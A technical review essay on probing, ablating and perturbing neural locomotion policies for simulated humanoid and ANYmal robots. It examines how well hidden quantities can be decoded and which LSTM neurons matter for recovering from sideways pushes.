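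Whether a quantity is a policy input or has a reward target does not determine how well it can be decoded. Inputs score from 0.46 to 0.97, and other quantities from 0.40 to 0.76. Quantities with a reward target score from 0.46 to 0.76, and those without one from 0.40 to 0.97. Linear velocity, which the policy never receives, scores far above angular velocity, which it receives at every step.

The grid can't rule out an effect of inputs or rewards, because it covers only eight quantities in one policy, and the reconstruction loss encouraged the network to keep all eight. Good control may also have lowered some scores, since the reward penalizes rolling and pitching.

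A probe for linear velocity could also score well by reading the commanded velocity, which the policy receives as input. With invented numbers, if the command has a variance of 1 and the robot's tracking error has an independent variance of 0.3, a probe that reads only the command gets an R² of 1 − 0.3/1.3 = 0.77, about what Pan and colleagues found. Probing for the difference between actual and commanded velocity, which the reward penalizes, would avoid this problem. Even then, neither a good probe score nor the reward term would show whether the policy regulates velocity.

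Lee and colleagues give no scores to compare, but their examples also show that a decoder can recover a quantity that was neither an input to the student nor a target of the teacher's reward. Their decoder tracked two such quantities, friction and the outside force on the body.

### What the auxiliary loss adds

Training the same network without the auxiliary loss and running the same probes would directly measure how much the loss adds to decodability. Pan and colleagues trained such a policy, and it earned less reward and progressed more slowly to difficult terrain than the full version. However, they compared only the training curves and did not report probing it. Their results therefore show that the loss helps the robot learn to walk on stairs, but not how much of the decodability comes from the loss.

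An older study suggests that a policy can store some unmeasured quantities without being trained to reconstruct them. *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020) trained recurrent policies for a two-legged robot while varying the body's physical properties. Decoders fitted afterwards to 40,000 samples of the hidden state recovered the pelvis's centre of mass much better from these policies than from policies trained on a fixed body. According to the paper, the policies did not need to encode joint mass and damping because one robust gait could handle their whole range, but the centre of mass varied too widely for that. This evidence suggests that a policy stores an unmeasured quantity if it has to act differently for different values.

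*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tests the question more directly, using abstract tasks with a known hidden state instead of robots. On simple tasks, training a recurrent policy to predict the hidden state made it almost no easier to decode, because PPO alone had already made it decodable. On a harder task, training on reward alone gave a probe score only 0.14 above its baseline. The margin rose to 0.38 when an extra observation revealed the hidden state 10% of the time, and to 0.47 with an added auxiliary loss for predicting that observation. Better observations accounted for most of this gain. The auxiliary loss had a larger effect on reward under unfamiliar conditions, raising it from 0.61 to 0.80.

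Policies barely encode some quantities unless an auxiliary loss trains them to. Leeftink and colleagues found that co-states were mostly absent from their recurrent policies until they added such a loss. It is unclear how much a blind walking policy's encoding of terrain depends on one. Stairs require different steps than flat ground, and each collision provides evidence of them, so reward alone may well produce a usable terrain signal. Probing the policy that Pan and colleagues trained without reconstruction would show whether it does for the humanoid.

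### One neuron or many

As with pendulum networks A and B, a linear probe on a whole layer gets the same score whether the encoding is localized or distributed. Ridge regression doesn't separate the two either, because its penalty is the sum of the squared weights, which stays the same when the encoding is rotated.

Inspecting the probe's weights can also be misleading. Suppose two neurons both output the slope. Weights of 1 and 0 would recover it, and so would weights of 0.5 and 0.5, but the ridge regression penalty is 1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. Ridge regression therefore spreads the weight, and the encoding looks distributed even though either neuron would be enough. Pan and colleagues note in an appendix that recovering a quantity from the whole representation doesn't imply that individual neurons correspond to separate physical quantities.

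A low probe score limits how closely any single neuron can follow a variable, because a weighted sum of all the neurons can predict it at least as well as any one of them, apart from errors in fitting. The R² for the humanoid's angular velocity is 0.46, so no neuron in the second hidden layer is likely to follow it closely in a linear way. The higher score for the forward slope, 0.66, could come from one neuron or from a hundred. Refitting the probe on the best single neuron, then the best two, four and eight, would show how quickly the score approaches 0.66.

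### Measuring the effect on the action

Pan and colleagues ran the policy for one second on its own reconstructions, feeding each reconstructed observation back in place of the real one. During steady climbing, the imagined robot kept climbing. Just after the first collision with a stair, its posture became badly unstable. This tests whether the reconstructions stay consistent over time. They did not feed the reconstructed terrain back into the policy, or change the policy's internal terrain signal and measure the resulting action.

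The influence of an estimate is easier to measure if the policy receives it as a separate input. *Toward Understanding Key Estimation in Learning Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (2024) calculated how sensitive a humanoid's actions were to each estimate. They were most sensitive to body velocity, then to the terrain heights around the feet, and least sensitive to body height. These results come from a different network, but they make it plausible that a blind walking policy would use estimates of both velocity and terrain if it had them.

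In SWAQ the estimates have no separate input, so the experimenter would have to shift the slope reading inside the trunk, as in the test suggested for cart-pole, and check whether the joint targets change as they do on a steeper staircase. If the shift is made in the second hidden layer and the output layer is linear, as is usual, multiplying the shift by the output weights gives the change in every joint target without running the robot.

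## Pushing a walking robot while disabling its neurons

Pan and colleagues measured what a linear probe can decode from a walking policy, but not how altering the policy's internal signals changes the robot's movement. In three studies from 2023 and 2024 that used no probes, Eugene Rush and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder altered a policy's activity while a robot walked, pushed the robot, and finally did both in the same trial.

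The robot is a simulated ANYmal. Every 20 milliseconds, its policy receives 36 numbers describing the body's velocities and orientation, the joints, and the commanded velocities, plus 140 depth measurements of the ground. These inputs include sideways velocity and roll rate (how fast the body tips to the left or right). Two feedforward layers process the inputs and pass the result to an LSTM with 128 units, and an output layer turns the LSTM's activity into 12 joint torques. Each LSTM unit has a cell state, which holds longer-term memory, and a hidden state, which goes to the output layer.

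### Activity that repeats with every stride

As Rush, Jayaram and Humbert found in *From Data-Fitting to Discovery* (2023), the main principal components of the LSTM's activity trace a smooth ellipse during steady walking, once per stride. The 12 torques trace something closer to a figure eight. To put a number on the difference, they used a measure called tangling:

tangling at time t = maximum over t′ of |ẋ(t) − ẋ(t′)|² / (|x(t) − x(t′)|² + ε)

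Here x is the activity, ẋ is its rate of change, t′ is any other moment and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For a point moving around a circle at one radian per second, the squared distances in the numerator and denominator are always equal, so tangling stays just below 1. Where a figure eight crosses itself, the activity passes through the same point at two moments in different directions, so the denominator shrinks to ε and tangling is high.

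The LSTM's activity was less tangled than the torques, just as earlier recordings from monkeys found motor cortex activity to be less tangled than muscle activity. This result describes the shape of the LSTM's activity but does not identify any physical variable that the activity represents. One would also expect a cyclic pattern from a policy that produces a cyclic gait.

The search for a "speed axis" comes closer to decoding. Rush and colleagues had the robot walk at seven commanded speeds between 0.8 and 2.0 metres per second, then looked for the combination of the third to twelfth principal components along which average activity differed most between speeds. The seven ellipses stack along this axis. But with ten adjustable coefficients and only seven speeds, some separation is almost guaranteed, and they did not test the axis on speeds left out of the fit. The robot's speed also stayed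 within about 10% of the command, so the axis may represent the command instead of the speed.

In their second 2023 paper, Rush and colleagues nudged the LSTM's activity during walking. A nudge along the first principal component caused a lasting shift in the gait's timing when it pointed in the direction the activity was moving around the ellipse. When the same nudge came later in the stride and pointed sideways to the path, the activity returned to the ellipse and the timing hardly changed. A nudge along the fourth component had little effect even though it pointed along the path.

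The lasting shift in timing suggests that the policy uses this LSTM activity to time its steps. Any stable cycle can stay shifted after a nudge, because nothing in it favours the old timing. But here the legs were partway through a stride, so if the LSTM had only been following them, the sensory inputs would have pulled its activity back to the old timing. The evidence is limited to one trial for each nudge in one network, and because a principal component mixes many neurons, the result doesn't show whether a few of them control the timing.

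### Three fixed points and seven

The same paper compares two recurrent policies. The training algorithm traced the causes of each reward back at most 16 steps (320 milliseconds) for one policy and 4 steps (80 milliseconds) for the other. After training with random forces, the 16-step policy reliably recovered from sideways pushes of 3 to 3.5 times body weight. The 4-step policy managed 2.5 times body weight in one direction and 1.5 in the other.

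Rush and colleagues set the sensory inputs to zero and searched both LSTMs for fixed points, much as in the pendulum study. The robust policy had three fixed points, two stable and one between them with a single unstable direction. The fragile policy had seven, of which only two were clearly stable. With no sensory input and a command to stand still, the fragile policy stepped on the spot while the robust one stood quietly.

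They give the extra unstable points as a reason for the fragile policy's poorer balance. This may be right, but the comparison covers only one network of each kind, and a walking robot never receives inputs of zero. Rush's dissertation, *Neural Basis of Locomotion in Legged Robots* (2024), also reports that the arrangement of fixed points grows more complex with training time, so their number may have more to do with the stage of training than with fragility. A feedforward policy, which has no fixed points of this kind, outperformed both recurrent policies when all three were trained without random forces.

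Rush and colleagues also suggest that the LSTM may encode the body's acceleration, which is not among the policy's inputs. A sideways force keeps the body accelerating for as long as it lasts, and they propose that the 16-step policy may be better at encoding this acceleration throughout a push. They acknowledge that "additional decoding analysis is required" to support this.

I would not expect acceleration to explain the difference between the two policies.

 

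A rough estimate of acceleration needs only two successive velocity readings, 20 milliseconds apart, well within the 4-step policy's training window. That window limits how far back training can trace causes, but not how long the trained network can retain information. To test whether a probe reads acceleration or only velocity, an experimenter could compare a push of 3 times body weight lasting 40 milliseconds with one of 1.5 times body weight lasting 80. Both add about 1.2 metres per second if nothing resists the push. Just before the two pushes end, a probe that reads acceleration should give different values for them, while one that reads only velocity should not.

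### Four training regimes

Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2024), in *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots*, trained four policies with the LSTM design and tested each by pushing the robot sideways for 80 milliseconds as it walked on flat ground. The table gives the recovery rate, which is the percentage of robots that regain their balance and keep walking, for a push of 3.5 times body weight. Each rate is averaged over pushes at different moments in the stride.

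| Policy | Ground in training | Random forces in training | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Flat | No | 0% |
| Disturbance | Flat | Yes | 0% |
| Terrain | Slopes, stairs and rough ground | No | 3.6% |
| Terrain-Disturbance | Slopes, stairs and rough ground | Yes | 54.1% |

With pushes of three times body weight, the Terrain-Disturbance policy recovered in 76.1% of trials and the Terrain policy in 21.0%. With pushes of twice body weight, the Terrain policy recovered in 91.0% of trials, while the Baseline policy almost always fell.

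The random forces in training never exceeded 0.24 times body weight along any axis. Rush and colleagues infer that the robot learned to recover mainly by losing its balance on difficult ground, not by being pushed. The Disturbance policy's failure supports this inference, since it trained with the same forces on flat ground and gained nothing. But the test push, at 3.5 times body weight, was less unfamiliar than the difference in force suggests. Training forces lasted one second on average, and 0.24 times body weight for one second delivers the same total momentum as 3 times body weight for 80 milliseconds, though it gives the robot longer to respond.

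The Terrain-Disturbance policy recovered in 98% of trials when the push came just as the left front and right hind feet landed, but in only 5% when it came 200 milliseconds later. The ablation experiments use the earlier timing, so the recovery rate is about 100% before any neurons are disabled.

### The hip reflex

After a push of 3.5 times body weight, the Terrain-Disturbance robot swings its right hind leg far out to the right before the foot lands, with the hip reaching about 150 degrees. This wide stance puts the supporting foot well beyond the body's centre of mass, where it can stop the fall. The Terrain robot's hip stops at around 100 degrees. Its foot touches the ground but doesn't stay there, and the robot rolls onto its side.

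Nobody programmed this response, which Rush and colleagues compare to the wider step people take when pushed sideways. The dissertation reports similar leg swings in several robot bodies. The policy moves the hip a long way so that something else can recover, much as cruise control changes a car's throttle on a hill to keep its speed steady. The hip angle is therefore clearly not what the policy holds steady.

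To find out which inputs the recovery needs, they fixed one input at a time at a constant value, usually zero, and pushed the robot again:

| Input held constant | Effect on ordinary walking | Recovery rate after the push |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways velocity | More sideslip | 0% |
| Roll rate | None visible | 12% |
| Roll angle | None visible | 55% |
| Forward velocity | Walks faster | 78% |
| Pitch rate | None visible | 99% |

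Holding all the joint angles constant also reduced recovery to 0%. Holding the sideways velocity and turning commands at zero had no effect, but they were already zero in these trials, so this result doesn't show whether recovery depends on them.

Testing a policy only during undisturbed walking can miss signals it uses, such as the roll rate. The roll rate normally stays near zero, so replacing it with zero changes almost nothing. But when a push makes the body roll, the same replacement causes most robots to fall.

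### Which neurons the recovery needs

Merel and colleagues had already held neurons at their average values while the virtual rodent moved, but they did not disturb its body. Rush and colleagues pushed a walking robot while holding chosen neurons at their average over a normal gait cycle, from before the push until the end of the response. A held neuron still contributes its average amount, but its output no longer changes with the stride or the push.

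To choose the neurons, they first calculated how much each one contributed to the torque at the right hind hip:

contribution = activation × ∂(hip torque) / ∂(activation)

They ranked neurons by how far this number departed from normal during the first gait cycle after the push. For example, if a neuron's output weight to the hip is 2 and its activation rises from 0.1 in an ordinary stride to 0.6 after the push, its contribution rises from 0.2 to 1.2. If the output layer is linear, as it usually is, the gradient for a hidden state is its output weight, so the product of gradient and activation is the neuron's exact share of the torque.

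The hidden states of units 13, 56, 101 and 108 stood out. Holding these four at their averages reduced the recovery rate from 100% to 42%.

The ranking worked less well for the memory that the LSTM carries over from the previous step. Ablating the top-ranked cell states was only slightly worse for the robot than ablating random ones, and ablating random carried-over hidden states did more damage than ablating the top-ranked ones. Rush and colleagues point out that this memory contributes little to the hip torque. The calculation also covers only one joint, but memory can help the robot recover through its other legs.

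They therefore held random sets of eight cell states and pushed the robot, in 400 trials. They then added eight more cell states at a time to each set until all 128 were held. For each neuron, they calculated how often the robot recovered in the trials where that neuron was held. In the first round, each neuron was held in only about 25 trials, so its recovery rate is a rough estimate, but seven cell states stood out: 6, 13, 18, 54, 60, 73 and 94.

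Holding just these seven reduced the recovery rate from 100% to 3%. Random sets did comparable damage only when they included nearly all 128 cell states. The virtual rodent study lacked this comparison with random neurons. The seven may partly compensate for one another. If the robot nearly always falls only when most of them are held, random sets would have to be very large to have the same effect, because even a random set of 100 contains all seven only about one time in six.

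This is some of the best evidence from any walking policy that a small group of neurons matters for a particular ability. It doesn't show that the neurons encode sideways velocity, because they might instead carry the recent velocity, the phase of the stride or part of the command to the legs, and losing any of these could also cause a fall.

Holding the seven cell states might also change the gait before the push. The robot still walked with all its recurrent neurons held at their averages, but at 1.6 metres per second instead of the commanded 2.0. Recovery depends so strongly on where the legs are that a change in gait could cause falls by itself. Rush and colleagues don't report how the robot walks without a push when only the seven cell states are held, which would be easy to check.

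### The push as a disturbance test

The reward penalizes two errors that a sideways push creates, (v* − v)² and p², where v is the sideways velocity, v* is its commanded value, and p is the roll rate. In these trials v* = 0, so v and p both have a target of zero. The push drives them away from zero, and the experimenters see whether the robot recovers. The experiment has the form of a disturbance test on two likely regulated variables, but Rush and colleagues present it as a measure of robustness and don't draw conclusions about regulation.

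A push of 3.5 times body weight for 80 milliseconds would give a freely sliding body a sideways velocity of about 2.7 metres per second, which is faster than the robot was walking forwards. A robot that keeps walking straight ahead has cancelled nearly all of that velocity. The recovery rate does not measure this directly because it is based on falls, so a robot that drifted to the right for the rest of the trial without falling could count as recovered. Checking that sideways velocity and roll rate return to their targets is not enough either, because both are zero for a robot lying on its side.

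The trials with fixed inputs add some evidence. Recovery fell to 0% without the sideways velocity reading, so the policy clearly uses it. But it could need that reading only to stay upright. In a simple pendulum model of balance, a foot stops a sideways fall if it lands at a distance of

v × √(height of the centre of mass / g)

to the side of the body. At 1 metre per second and a height of half a metre, that is 23 centimetres. A policy that only avoided falling would still have to know v to place the foot, even if it didn't mind drifting.

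The effect on ordinary walking is therefore more informative. Without the reading, the robot slipped sideways more even when nothing pushed it. This suggests that the policy normally uses the reading to limit sideways movement, as expected if the policy regulates sideways velocity.

Forward velocity gives a similar result. With its reading fixed at zero, the robot walked faster and faster until it fell. Fixing the reading removes the speed feedback, although Rush and colleagues call the effect positive feedback. However fast the robot goes, the policy receives a speed of zero and a command of 2.0, so it keeps acting as though the robot were too slow, as a speed regulator with a stuck speedometer would.

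A smaller change, such as adding 0.3 metres per second to the sideways velocity reading at every step, would be a cleaner test because it leaves the feedback intact. If the policy holds this reading at zero, the robot should then walk steadily at 0.3 metres per second in the opposite direction, but there is no reason to expect that speed if the policy uses the reading only to prevent falls.

### Separating velocity from balance

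The shove disturbs sideways velocity, roll rate and roll angle at almost the same time, so other disturbances are needed to separate them. A steady sideways force of 5% of body weight would be too weak to knock the robot over, and a policy that regulates sideways velocity should keep the robot from drifting. A brief twist about the body's long axis, with no net sideways force, would mainly disturb the roll.

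An analysis also needs to distinguish roll rate from roll angle, for much the same reason as optical velocity and optical acceleration in the outfielder problem. A robot that holds a 20-degree lean to the right has a roll rate of zero. If the policy returns the body to upright, it must be correcting the angle as well as the rate, although the main reward terms penalize only the rate.

Each disturbance also needs a replay of the torques from an undisturbed run for comparison. Rush and colleagues describe the policy's outputs as torques, but the published code would be worth checking for a feedback rule outside the network, like the one in Rudin and colleagues' ANYmal controller.

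To find where the variable is represented, researchers would next have to fit linear probes for sideways velocity, roll rate and acceleration to the LSTM's activity during pushes of many sizes and directions. They would then compare these with probes on an untrained LSTM. Refitting the probes on the seven critical cell states alone would show whether those neurons represent any of the three variables. Finally, researchers would shift the LSTM's representation of sideways velocity while the robot walks undisturbed. If the right hind leg swings out as it does after a real push, the policy uses that representation for the reflex.

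All of this would need repeating in policies trained from different random seeds. Unit 13 in one network need not correspond to unit 13 in another, and it is unknown whether a second network would also depend on about seven cell states.

### Studies since 2024

No later study seems to have combined physical pushes with changes to individual neurons in a walking policy, though several have done one or the other.

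The closest study that alters neural activity is an unreviewed preprint on a simulated humanoid, *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a network with 3,609 recurrent neurons, labelled after cells in a fly's nervous system. The robot completed 19 of 21 walks over different ground and at different speeds. When they reset all the recurrent activity to zero before every step, it completed none and always fell within 1.3 seconds. They did not test the robot with pushes.

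ANYmal could still walk with its recurrent neurons held constant, so the humanoid seems to depend far more on memory. But the two ablations are not equivalent. Each neuron in the humanoid's network follows the rule

new activation = (1 − α) × old activation + α × (response to current input and other neurons)

with α between about 0.15 and 0.71. Resetting the old activation to zero therefore also limits each neuron to between 15% and 71% of its current response. The robot may have fallen partly because its outputs were too weak. Holding the neurons at their gait-cycle averages, as Rush and colleagues did, would be a fairer comparison.

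*Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026) describes policies trained without one of their usual kinds of action and then subjected to sudden changes in velocity. Removing the ability to adjust where the feet land reduced survival from 77.43% to 66.60%, while removing any one of four other kinds of action reduced it by at most 2.37 percentage points. All the policies survived when nothing disturbed them, so the lower survival rate reflects worse recovery from disturbances. Foot placement mattered most for sideways disturbances, which fits the hip reflex. However, these policies were trained without the missing action, so the result doesn't show how an intact network adjusts foot placement.

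Recovery in ANYmal varied with the phase of the stride, and the network's internal organization may vary too. In *Mind the Phase*, Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026) found structure in walking policies that appears only when each gait phase is analyzed separately. They measured how many independent input directions affect the output, without intervening on the network. An experimenter looking for the neurons behind the hip reflex would benefit from repeating the search at several phases.

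A technique from *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) could make such a search more specific. The paper tested which of two encoders a trained policy relied on by shuffling one encoder's output among 1,000 simulated robots at every step, so that each robot received realistic values from another robot. The humanoid relied mainly on one encoder and the four-legged robot on the other. The same exchange would work on the seven cell states in ANYmal. A robot pushed to the right could be given the seven values from a robot pushed to the left at the same phase. If it then swung out the wrong leg, those seven neurons would have to carry the direction of the push.
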